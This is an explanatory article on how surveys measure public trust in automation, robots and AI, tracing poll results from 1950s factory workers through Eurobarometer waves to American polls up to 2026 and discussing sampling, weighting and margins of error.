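# How public trust in automation and AI has shifted, and what it has meant for regulation

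## What do surveys of trust in machines measure?

Public trust in automation is people's willingness to rely on machines for work or decisions once left to humans. Pollsters have asked about it since the 1950s. They have asked people across Europe about robots since 2012, and have asked Americans every year since 2021 about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that performs tasks such as recognising speech or writing text. People use the answers in debates over how strictly to regulate these systems, usually under the single label "trust in AI".

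Surveys of trust in machines measure several different attitudes. The same person can feel uneasy about AI in general, be glad to have it forecast the weather, refuse to ride in a driverless car, distrust the company that built the car, and doubt that any government agency could keep the company in check. Pollsters ask about these attitudes using words like comfort, concern, fear and confidence, which don't mean the same thing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that researchers also often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about it.

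### Trust and calibrated trust

The standard definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability matters because a person who loses nothing when the machine fails has no need to trust it.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. The same gap appears in polls. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected a positive one. Rising use is therefore poor evidence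 of rising trust.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability "overtrust", which leads to misuse. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of capability leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

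Low trust can therefore be justified. If a tool gives wrong answers a third of the time, a person who won't rely on it has judged it correctly. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Applying that standard requires measuring both people's trust and the machine's performance, and a poll measures only trust. Performance measurements exist for driverless cars, but they hardly could for "AI" as a whole, because the term covers both weather models and companion chatbots, and there is no single level of performance for a general attitude to match.

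In most of the experiments behind Lee and See's review, people worked directly with a machine and adjusted their trust as they watched it succeed or fail. The system's worst behaviour affected their trust more than its average behaviour did, and a small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one. Poll respondents often lack that experience. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reported how comfortable Americans would be in such a car, but only one in twenty said they had ridden in one. The rest had to rely on reputation, news and their view of the institutions involved. Lee and See point out that people similarly trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Attitudes to companies and regulators may well shape attitudes to the machines, which is a good reason to measure them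 separately.

### Five questions, five answers

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks the best-known survey question about general feelings towards AI. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026).

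People who worry about AI in general may still want it used for particular tasks. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, yet 35% wanted it to play a big role in weather forecasting and 39% a small one. For advising people about their faith in God, the figures were 3% and 8%. Answers also vary by task when the question uses the word "trust". YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions.

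Questions about fear of a device are narrower still, because respondents have to imagine being inside it. AAA, the American motoring association, asks drivers about riding in a self-driving vehicle. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that in the 2025 survey six in ten were afraid and 13% would trust it. Pew asked all adults how comfortable they were with driverless cars in February 2026, and Bishop reports that 71% were not too or not at all comfortable, 16% were somewhat comfortable, and 7% were extremely or very comfortable. The share of Americans at ease with driverless cars could therefore be put at 7%, 13% or 23%, depending on which survey is used and whether "somewhat comfortable" counts, a step that AAA's scale lacks.

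The last two kinds of question concern institutions. Gottfried and colleagues report that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. The same people answered both questions on the same scale, so wording can't explain the whole gap. The figure for companies was the same in 2024, while the figure for the government had risen from 62%. Low confidence in the regulator doesn't necessarily mean that people want less regulation. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) project, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

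### What a middle option does

Pew offers "equally concerned and excited" as a middle option, and more than a third of respondents chose it in 2026. Counting them with the concerned gives 89% of Americans who are at least as concerned as excited, while counting them with the excited gives 46% who are at least as excited as concerned. Both figures are correct, but neither is a good substitute for the separate percentages for all three answers.

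Leaving out a middle option changes the result much more. In 2026, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Another 39% chose more harm than good, which leaves at most 9% for more good than harm. Quinnipiac University (2026) did not offer the middle option in its March 2026 poll, and got 55% for more harm and 34% for more good. Some of the difference must come from elsewhere, since Quinnipiac interviewed by telephone and asked about people's daily lives. Still, a reader who saw only the Quinnipiac poll would think far more people favored AI than a reader who saw only Gallup's.

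How people take a survey also affects their answers. They tend to give more socially acceptable answers to a live interviewer than on a screen. People who hear a list of options lean towards the last ones, while people who read it lean towards the first, which is one reason Pew reverses the order of its two opposed answers for some respondents. Pew ran its surveys entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024 and has since included some telephone interviews. In June 2026, 126 of 3,488 respondents answered by telephone, too few to have changed the overall results much.

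### From 3,488 people to a country

A sample can represent a population if its members are chosen at random. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes mailing invitations to a random sample of home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes part. Those who agree join a standing panel, and each survey goes to a random selection of panel members.

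About 12% of people answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited from among them joined the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active by June 2026, and 86% of the members selected completed the survey. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

Pollsters use weighting to correct for samples that don't match the population. If young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the country, the pollster counts each young man's answers more heavily. Pew weights by education, race, party, religion, frequency of internet use and 2024 vote, among other things. Weighting works only to the extent that, within each group, the people who respond resemble those who don't. If Americans who distrust technology also throw away letters from pollsters, weighting by age and education won't correct for their absence, though weighting by internet use may help a little.

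Other polls use volunteers. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland, surveyed 1,202 adults from online panels that anyone can join. Its weights ranged from 0.13 to 2.36, so one person's answers could count 18 times as much as another's. Because the respondents were not chosen at random, the stated margin of error of 3 points holds only if the weighting corrected for any differences between people who volunteer and people who don't.

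### Is a two-point rise a rise?

The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that reflects chance in the draw, usually at 95% confidence: a pollster who drew the sample again and again would catch the true figure within the range about 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share giving an answer. The margin is widest at *p* = 0.5, and pollsters publish that value. With 3,488 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 3,488), or 1.7 percentage points.

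Pew Research Center publishes a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for its survey of 3,488 people, compared with 1.66 for a simple random sample of that size. The difference comes mainly from weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others and so makes the results more subject to chance. Pew had also sampled extra Asian Americans in order to describe them better, then weighted them back down to their share of the population. Statisticians express the loss of precision as a design effect, roughly 1 plus the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. Here (1.8 / 1.66)² gives a design effect of about 1.2, so the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,000. The Annenberg Public Policy Center publishes a much larger design effect of 1.67, which makes its 1,320 interviews equivalent to about 790.

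Now take the share of Americans more concerned than excited, which went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The 2025 poll had a margin of 1.6 points, as Pew Research Center states. Both figures carry error, so the margin on the change is larger than either:

√(1.6² + 1.8²) = 2.4 points

A rise of 2 points is within the margin of error. The figures are also rounded, so the unrounded change could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. Concern may have risen slightly or stayed the same.

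The 15-point rise from 37% in November 2021 is too large to be explained by chance. Even if the 2021 poll's margin of error were twice that of the 2026 poll, the margin on the change would be only 4 points. For chance to explain the rise, the 2021 poll would have to have surveyed only about 40 people.

The rise could also reflect a change in the question's wording, not just chance. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and it later dropped "computer programs". But the December 2022 poll, which used the new wording, found 38%, and the rise from there is still 14 points.

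Series like this are close to repeated cross-sections, in which researchers ask a new sample the same question each time. They show how the population changes but little about individuals. Bishop found that among people who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea, while among everyone else only 5% did. A single poll can't show whether riding made people comfortable or whether people who were already comfortable were more likely to ride.

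To see whether individuals change their views, a pollster has to interview the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this in 2026, interviewing 1,241 people in late winter and again in summer. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country slipped from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. The correlation between people's answers in the two rounds was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept their place on the scale. So although the total barely moved, many people had changed their minds in one direction or the other, or had chosen a different answer without much thought.

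## How have views of robots and workplace automation changed since the 1950s?

No pollster has asked the public the same question about automation from the 1950s to the present. The record consists of shorter series, each with its own wording, and one of the earliest polls shows how much wording matters. Benjamin Fairless, chairman of United States Steel, reported it in *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955), a speech printed by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. The Public Opinion Index had recently polled more than a thousand factory workers, he said, and they favoured more new and improved machines by about three to one but opposed "more automation" by three to two.

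Fairless argued that the two were the same and that workers feared only a strange new word. As chairman of a steel company, he had an interest in that conclusion, and the ratios come second-hand, without percentages or the full questions. The workers may have seen a real difference. According to the magazine The American Interest, the consultant John Diebold, who gave "automation" its modern meaning in 1952, used it for a factory redesigned around automatic processes, not one with a few new machines added. A worker could welcome a better lathe and still object to a factory redesigned that way.

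The magazine's history also links the mood of the time to the economy. Unemployment stayed high after the recession of 1958, and in 1964 a group of activists and technologists warned President Johnson that machines were pushing people out of work. Unemployment then fell to 3.4%, and the debate stopped. But this history covers what commentators wrote, so it is weak evidence of what the public thought.

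### Californians in the 1970s

The public's view is clearer in 1972, when interviewers spent about an hour with each of 980 adult Californians for *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974). They asked how far several technologies had changed life for better or worse. For automated factories, 64% said better and 19% said worse. More people said better for household appliances (93%) and cars (73%), and fewer did for the space program (61%) and the atomic bomb (49%).

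Two years later, La Porte and Metlay asked a new sample of 316 people the same question, and 67% answered "better". With a sample that small, the margin of error on the change is about 6 points, so opinion had probably not moved. They also went back to 472 of the original respondents. About two thirds gave the same answer on automated factories as before, or an adjacent one.

These people were judging factories that already existed. They were less positive when the 1974 interviewers asked whether further technology would help with providing jobs, with 49% saying it would help and 24% saying it would make the problem worse. Opinions also depended on what the technology was used for. In the same year, 73% said computers had made life better, but of twelve possible future technologies, Californians were most opposed to computer banks of data about the public.

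### Do machines create more jobs than they eliminate?

The longest American survey series on automation and jobs comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research. In eight telephone surveys between 1983 and 2003, respondents said whether they agreed that "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate".

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe repeated the question in 2018, replacing "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI". *Trend across time*, part of their report for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives the results. Disagreement was about as common as in the NSF surveys, but agreement had fallen by 12 percentage points since 2003, and the share answering "don't know" had risen by 18.

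Agreement that machines create jobs on balance fell 12 points while "don't know" answers rose 18, so disagreement must have fallen by about 6. People moved toward having no opinion, which doesn't fit the usual summary that Americans have become more afraid of machines taking jobs.

Zhang and Dafoe offer three possible explanations for these changes. Public opinion may really have changed. The new wording also covers technologies that could reach far more of the economy, which may leave people less sure what to answer. Finally, the NSF surveyed by telephone and Zhang and Dafoe online, and some studies find that people choose "don't know" more often online, while others find no such effect.

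The figures help a little in choosing between these. Disagreement outnumbered agreement in 2018, so agreement can't have been more than about 6 points ahead in 2003. If the screen had drawn "don't know" answers from both camps in proportion to their size, the two would have lost similar amounts, but agreement lost twice as much. That looks like some real loss of optimism, though it could also be politeness towards the NSF's live interviewers.

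The NSF question gave no time frame for the job gains and losses, so Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to a version with no date or to one that specified 10, 20 or 50 years. Agreement rose slightly with the longer time frames, but the differences were not statistically significant. They found this puzzling, because people who expect machines to take over more and more tasks should be more pessimistic about later dates. They suggest that people may expect disruption soon and adjustment later. It seems at least as likely that most respondents had no forecast for a particular date in mind. About a quarter of each group said they didn't know.

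Other American polls of those years found more worry than hope. Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) reported more worry than enthusiasm about several expected forms of automation, from driverless vehicles to machines that do many human jobs. The World Economic Forum's *How Americans see automation and the workplace in 7 charts* (2019), a summary of Pew's findings, reported that if robots and computers did most of today's jobs by 2050, about 76% of respondents thought inequality would increase and 33% thought many new, better-paying jobs were likely.

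However, people tended to see automation as a threat to other people's jobs more than their own. In December 2018, 82% of adults expected robots and computers to do much of the work then done by humans by 2050, but only 37% of workers expected this of their own type of job (Pew Research Center, 2019). The word "automation", which had troubled factory workers in 1955, also no longer made people think first of layoffs. When Ipsos' *Americans' Attitudes Toward Automation* (2017) asked 1,008 adults under 65 what the word made them think of, robots topped the list and job loss came eighth.

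### Robots in Europe, 2012 to 2017

Europe has a shorter but better record, because the European Commission has asked people in every member state closely related questions. Its Eurobarometer surveys interview a random sample of roughly 1,000 people aged 15 or over in most countries, mainly face to face.

Gnambs and Appel (2019), in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, combined the March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017 waves, with 80,396 respondents in 27 countries. Interviewers first described a robot as a machine that can help people without constant guidance, for example as "a kind of co-worker helping on the factory floor". They then asked whether respondents had a positive view of robots, whether robots are good for society, and whether they are necessary for work that is too hard or dangerous for people. Gnambs and Appel scored each answer from 0 to 3 and added the scores to measure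 general appraisal on a scale from 0 to 9.

The average fell from 6.20 in 2012 to 6.01 in 2014 and 5.79 in 2017. With samples this large, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the authors judge changes by their size relative to the spread of individual answers. They divide the change in the average by the standard deviation, and the result is called *d*:

*d* = (5.79 − 6.20) / 1.93 = −0.21

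They count 0.20 as a small effect and 0.30 as a moderate one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a value of −0.21 means the average European of 2017 would have been at about the 42nd percentile in 2012. The shift is real, but the average remained well above the middle of the scale at 4.5.

Other questions asked how comfortable people would be with a robot in a particular role, from 0 for totally uncomfortable to 9 for totally comfortable. Those answers did not all move the same way:

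| Role | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Serving elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Performing surgery on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Driving you in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Comfort with robots at work fell by 0.30 standard deviations, from above the middle of the scale to below it, with almost all of the drop coming after 2014. Comfort with robot surgery rose by 0.09 standard deviations and comfort with driverless cars by 0.05, both below the threshold for a small effect. Europeans became somewhat less positive about robots in general and clearly less comfortable with robots at work, while their low comfort with robots in riskier roles barely changed. This description fits the numbers better than the abstract's broader claim of a marked negative trend in opinion about robots.

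The decline also varied by country. Attitudes fell by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, two of the countries most favorable to robots, but hardly changed in Italy and Portugal. Gnambs and Appel suspect that news stories about robots replacing workers caused the drop after 2014, but they had no measure of media coverage to test this.

### When "robots" became "robots and AI"

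Any longer trend is uncertain because the Commission did not keep its questions the same. In 2012 and 2014 it asked about robots. The archive notes of UniData, an Italian data service, list artificial intelligence beside robots among the topics of the 2017 module, and Innovators Magazine reported at the time that 68% of Europeans thought "robots and artificial intelligence" good for society. Gnambs and Appel give the general items with "robots" alone for all three waves. They checked that the three items related to one another in the same way each time. That check would detect one item drifting from the others, but not an extra phrase that lowered all three at once.

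Some of the fall in general appraisal between 2014 and 2017 may therefore reflect the addition of "artificial intelligence" to the wording. The added phrase can't account for all of the overall decline, because nearly half of it came before 2014, when the wording was still "robots", and the item that fell furthest concerned a robot assisting at work.

The survey changed more in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (European Commission, 2024) reports interviews with 26,415 people in April and May of that year. Respondents rated the use of robots and AI "in the workplace", whereas earlier waves had asked for a general view. The United Kingdom, which took part in the first three waves, had left the European Union by then.

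With those warnings in mind, the main answers from 2012 and 2014 can be compared. The 2012 figures come from European Commission (2012). The 2014 figures come from Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015), euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on autonomous systems published by the EC* (2015), and Juretzki's Commission slides, *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*. Where a source gives only a later figure and the change since the previous wave, the earlier figure is calculated from those, so some entries may be off by a point.

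| Share of Europeans who | 2012 (robots) | 2014 (robots) | 2017 (robots and AI) | 2024 (robots and AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a positive view | 70% | 64% | 61% | 62% (of use at work) |
| call them good for society | 76% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| say they steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| say they need careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |

The share of Europeans who believe robots and AI are good for society fell in every wave, by 13 points in total over twelve years. This is the best evidence of a lasting decline, because the share fell by about as much before the question's wording changed as after. But the share who fear that robots and AI steal jobs stayed at about 70% until 2017 and then fell. In 2024, 66% agreed that more jobs will disappear than appear, down 8 points since 2017.

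The steepest drop in the 2024 report was in the share of people who thought the latest digital technologies had a good effect on the economy. It was 62%, 13 points lower than in 2017, while the share seeing a bad effect rose by 10 points to 23%. Here too the question had changed, because the Commission had added an introduction that named ChatGPT and described AI as a tool for monitoring and evaluating workers. People who heard that introduction may well have been less positive about "digital technologies" than people in 2017, who could think of smartphones instead. The fall appeared in all 27 countries, which either the changed question or a change in opinion across the continent could explain. The European Commission's press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), led with the majorities in favour and left out the declines.

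The share of people who want careful management also fell, from 91% to 84%, but is still higher than in any other row of the table. In December 2019, 80% thought a digital service should tell them when it uses AI (European Commission, 2020).

### Who is wary of robots?

Men have viewed robots more favourably than women in every wave of the European surveys. Gnambs and Appel put the gap in general appraisal at 0.21 standard deviations, as large as the overall decline in appraisal from 2012 to 2017. In 2024, 66% of men and 59% of women had a positive view of robots and AI at work.

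Education matters about as much. In Gnambs and Appel's data, three extra years of education were associated with views 0.19 standard deviations more positive. In 2024, 71% of people who had studied to the age of 20 or beyond were positive about robots and AI at work, compared with 42% of those who had left school by 15. But La Porte and Metlay found no significant difference by education in how Californians judged existing technologies, though richer people saw more benefit than poorer ones. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of more than 9,000 workers in several countries, found that more schooling was sometimes associated with more negative views of automation. One possible explanation is that software now affects the office jobs that schooling used to protect, but a single survey can't confirm that.

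Occupation has a small effect on views of robots. After taking education, age and sex into account, Gnambs and Appel found that white-collar workers were more favourable than blue-collar workers by only 0.08 standard deviations. They conclude that people with less to gain and more to lose see robots critically, but their results by role don't fit that well. If blue-collar workers were less favourable because they feared for their jobs, the gap should be widest for robots at work, yet it was 0.08 there, 0.11 for surgery and 0.16 for driverless cars. Countries with higher unemployment were, if anything, slightly more favourable to robots. That is weak evidence against the idea that worry about automation simply follows the economy, although comparing countries is a poor substitute for tracking one country as its economy changes.

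In the 2024 report, 74% of people aged 15 to 24 were positive about robots and AI at work, against 54% of those aged 55 and over. Gnambs and Appel found almost no effect of age in the earlier waves once they held education and occupation constant. Older Europeans left school earlier on average, so a raw comparison of age groups also compares people with different amounts of schooling. The gap may also have widened since 2017, but the Commission's percentages don't distinguish between these two explanations.

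### Familiarity and closeness

Two theories make opposite predictions about these attitudes. The first holds that people distrust what they don't know, so opinion should warm as robots spread. The second comes from the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Neal Miller, who studied goals that both attract and repel people. The attraction is stronger when the goal is far away, but the urge to avoid it grows faster than the attraction as the goal gets closer. Applied to robots, this means people will like the idea until the machine is about to arrive.

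Every Eurobarometer wave seems at first to support the idea that familiarity improves people's views of robots and automation. In 2012, 88% of people with personal experience of robots viewed them positively, against 68% of those without it. In 2014, the figures were 82% and 60%. *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (European Commission, 2017), the summary of the 2017 wave, likewise reports that people who use or know more about new technologies are more likely to view them positively and trust them. In 2024, 79% of people who knew how their employer used digital technologies to manage staff were positive about robots and AI at work, against 46% of those who did not know.

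As with rides in driverless cars, these comparisons can't show whether contact with robots or a favourable view of them came first. Managers, the most favourable occupational group, probably also know more about their firm's systems. Contact doesn't explain the trend either. According to euRobotics, the share of Europeans with a robot at home or at work rose from one in eight in 2012 to one in seven in 2014, or by about 1.8 points. Even if contact caused the whole 20-point difference in 2012 between people with and without experience of robots, this increase would have raised the overall positive share by only 0.018 × 20, or about 0.4 points. Instead, the share fell by 6 points. Opinion fell by 6 points among people with experience and by 8 among people without it, so something was lowering opinion in both groups.

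The theory of approach and avoidance fits the period from 2012 to 2017 better. Of the four roles in the survey, robots at work were the nearest prospect, and comfort with them fell most. Robot surgeons and driverless cars were remote for nearly everyone, and comfort with them rose slightly. The theory fits less well after 2017. By 2024 AI had arrived in many workplaces, so the theory would predict more fear for jobs, but that fear had fallen in 24 of the 27 countries. The American workers who expected machines to take over other people's jobs but not their own suggest why nearness is hard to test with a poll, because people may not feel that a machine is near until it affects their own work.

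Both theories also treat robots as a single category, but by 2024 Europeans' approval varied widely by use. Two thirds (67%) approved of digital technologies that improve workers' safety, while 49% approved of using them to allocate tasks and shifts and 44% disapproved. Only 31% approved of monitoring workers, and 16% of firing them automatically. Working beside a robot arm for years gives someone no reason to be comfortable with software that can fire them.

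Workers' views of automation seem to depend more on what they stand to gain than on how much say they have. In the 2024 survey of 9,000 workers, those who felt valued by their employer, solved complex problems or wanted promotion were more likely to see new technology as beneficial. In an experiment by the same researchers, the prospect of a financial reward improved workers' views of automation, while the prospect of more input into how a firm used it had no significant effect. Yet 77% of Europeans said in 2024 that it was important to involve workers in designing and adopting new technologies. These results are compatible because people can want a say in how a technology is used even if having one doesn't make them like it more.

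## How has American opinion of AI changed since 2021?

Americans became much more worried about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, and the national figure has hardly moved since. Pew's yearly question about concern and excitement gives the clearest record. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) lists all six results:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
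|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose 15 points, 14 of them in the eight months before August 2023. The four results since then have all been between 50% and 52%, and the differences are within the margin of error.

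### What happened in 2023?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. When Pew interviewed people in mid-December, concern about AI was only one point higher than a year earlier. The release alone did not alarm people, so the cause of their alarm came in the following months.

Americans were still mildly in favour of AI going into 2022. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a weekly survey, run from 2020 into 2022, of how strongly Americans opposed or supported developing AI. The average answer never fell below the midpoint of the scale in any of the 82 weeks.

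Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 33% of Americans had heard a lot about AI by August 2023, up 7 points since December 2022. Greater awareness can't explain the rise in concern by itself. In December 2022, 31% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. If people had only moved from hearing a little to hearing a lot, national concern would have fallen slightly. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little.

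The tone of the news may have mattered more to public opinion than the amount. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a study of newspaper headlines before and after ChatGPT's launch, which found that coverage of AI increased and became more negative, a change driven by regional papers. But counting headlines can't show whether they changed readers' minds.

The Swiss became warier over the same period, so the cause was probably not purely American. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman et al., 2025) compares surveys of about 1,500 people in early 2022 and another 1,500 in July and August 2023, both using the same definition of AI. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven kinds of decision covered. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose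 from 18% to 26%. Comparing two dates can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events in between, but it's hard to think of another event that would have had the same effect in both countries.

### Why did Gallup find an improvement?

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans about AI every spring since 2023, and for two years their results looked much more positive than Pew's. The figures below come from Gallup's 2026 release and two earlier ones, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025).

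| Share of Americans who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| say it does equal amounts of both | 50% | 56% | 57% | 52% |
| trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| expect AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Neither organisation's result looks like sampling error. Both recruit their panels at random, and Gallup (2025) gives margins of error of 1.8 points for 2023 and 2.1 for 2024, so the margin on the change between those years is 2.8 points. The share of respondents answering "more harm than good" fell by 9 points.

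The series differ partly because they began at different times. Gallup first asked in May 2023, when the rise in concern was probably well under way, so its 40% may have been close to a peak. The later fall to 31% doesn't mean that opinion had returned to its 2021 level.

The questions also differ in that Gallup asks people to judge AI's effects so far, while Pew asks how they feel about seeing more of it. Someone who thinks AI's harms and benefits balance out can still be more concerned than excited about its spread. Gallup's figures fit this, because people who left the "more harm" group between 2023 and 2025 mostly moved to "equal amounts of both" and hardly any became enthusiasts. Pew would record no change if someone went from very worried to slightly worried.

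Pew's and Gallup's trends are closer among adults under 30. In Pew's surveys, the share of this group more concerned than excited about AI was 42% in 2023, 39% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. In Gallup's, the share who said AI does more harm than good was 30%, 27%, 36% and 47% in the same years. The yearly changes are similar, so the trends differ mainly among people 30 and older.

Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population, so the figures for older adults can be estimated. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults 30 and over who thought AI does more harm than good fell from about 43% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. In Pew's surveys, the share of them more concerned than excited about AI fell from about 55% to 51% over the same period. Pew's total barely moved because younger adults became more worried.

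Gallup's results have also swung further than Pew's in the other direction. The share of people answering "more harm than good" rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026, while Pew's concern figure rose by 2. Because more than half the country chooses Gallup's middle answer, a modest change of mood may be enough to change many people's responses.

Neither series shows Americans becoming positive about AI. Roser compared five recent surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views in every one (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026).

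### Young adults

Concern among under-30s has risen by 24 points since 2021, more than in any other age group. Most of that came after 2024, when concern in the country as a whole was flat:

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
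| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 13 points among Americans under 30, the change Pew Research Center highlights, and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The two groups are similar in size, so the changes cancelled out and the national figure was 52% in both years. Both changes are too large to be explained by sampling error. The margins of error in the June 2025 survey were 4.2 points for under-30s and 3.1 for people aged 50 to 64, and those in the smaller 2026 survey were somewhat wider.

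Most of the 16-point rise in concern among young adults since 2024 must come from people who changed their minds. The surveys don't follow individuals, so some of the rise could come from new people entering the age group, but only about a sixth of 18-to-29-year-olds are replaced every two years. Even if the newcomers of 2025 and 2026 were 30 points more concerned than the people they replaced, that would add only 5 points.

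Young adults have also lost trust in how companies use AI. Gallup found that the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. In February 2026, however, YouGov (2026) found that younger Americans were more likely than older ones to trust AI itself, although most did not.

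Which age group is the most negative about AI depends on the question. People aged 65 and over remain the most likely to be more concerned than excited. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 48% of under-30s expected a negative one, and 35% of people aged 65 and over did. Part of that gap exists because 21% of the older group said they weren't sure, compared with 8% of the younger. Among those who gave an opinion, about 52% of under-30s and 44% of the older group expected a negative effect, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8.

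Young adults seem to worry about AI's effect on people's minds as well as their prospects. In June 2025, 61% of under-30s expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, 2025). Young adults have also become more pessimistic about AI in medicine since 2022, according to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026).

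### Gender, education and income

Women are more concerned about AI than men. In June 2025, 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center found almost no difference between the parties on this question. The gender gap in chatbot use narrowed from 11 points in 2024 to 3 points in February 2026, when 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of women expected AI to harm society and 11% expected it to help, compared with 36% and 22% of men. This may be partly because men are still more likely to use chatbots daily and to say the tools help their productivity (35% against 25%).

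Americans with more education are less likely to say AI concerns them more than it excites them, but they are more likely to rate both its risks and its benefits as high. In the June 2025 survey, 43% of people with a postgraduate degree were more concerned than excited, compared with 54% of those with a high school diploma or less. When Pew asked about risks and benefits separately, 61% of postgraduates rated the risks to society as high, compared with 51% of the least educated group, and 33% rated the benefits as high, compared with 20%. Postgraduates were also less likely to be unsure.

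Americans' views of AI differ by income most clearly when they consider its effect on their own lives. Gottfried and colleagues found that 34% of upper-income adults expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, while 24% expected a negative effect. Among lower-income adults, 17% expected a positive effect and 32% a negative one. Even among upper-income adults, more expected AI to harm society than to benefit it (33% to 23%).

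Asian Americans are the only racial or ethnic group in the same survey in which more people expect AI to do them good than harm, by 41% to 20%. They are also far more likely than others to use chatbots, and 70% do. The survey reached only Asian Americans who speak English, and the group's margin of error is 5.6 points, which is too small to explain the difference.

### Half of adults now use chatbots

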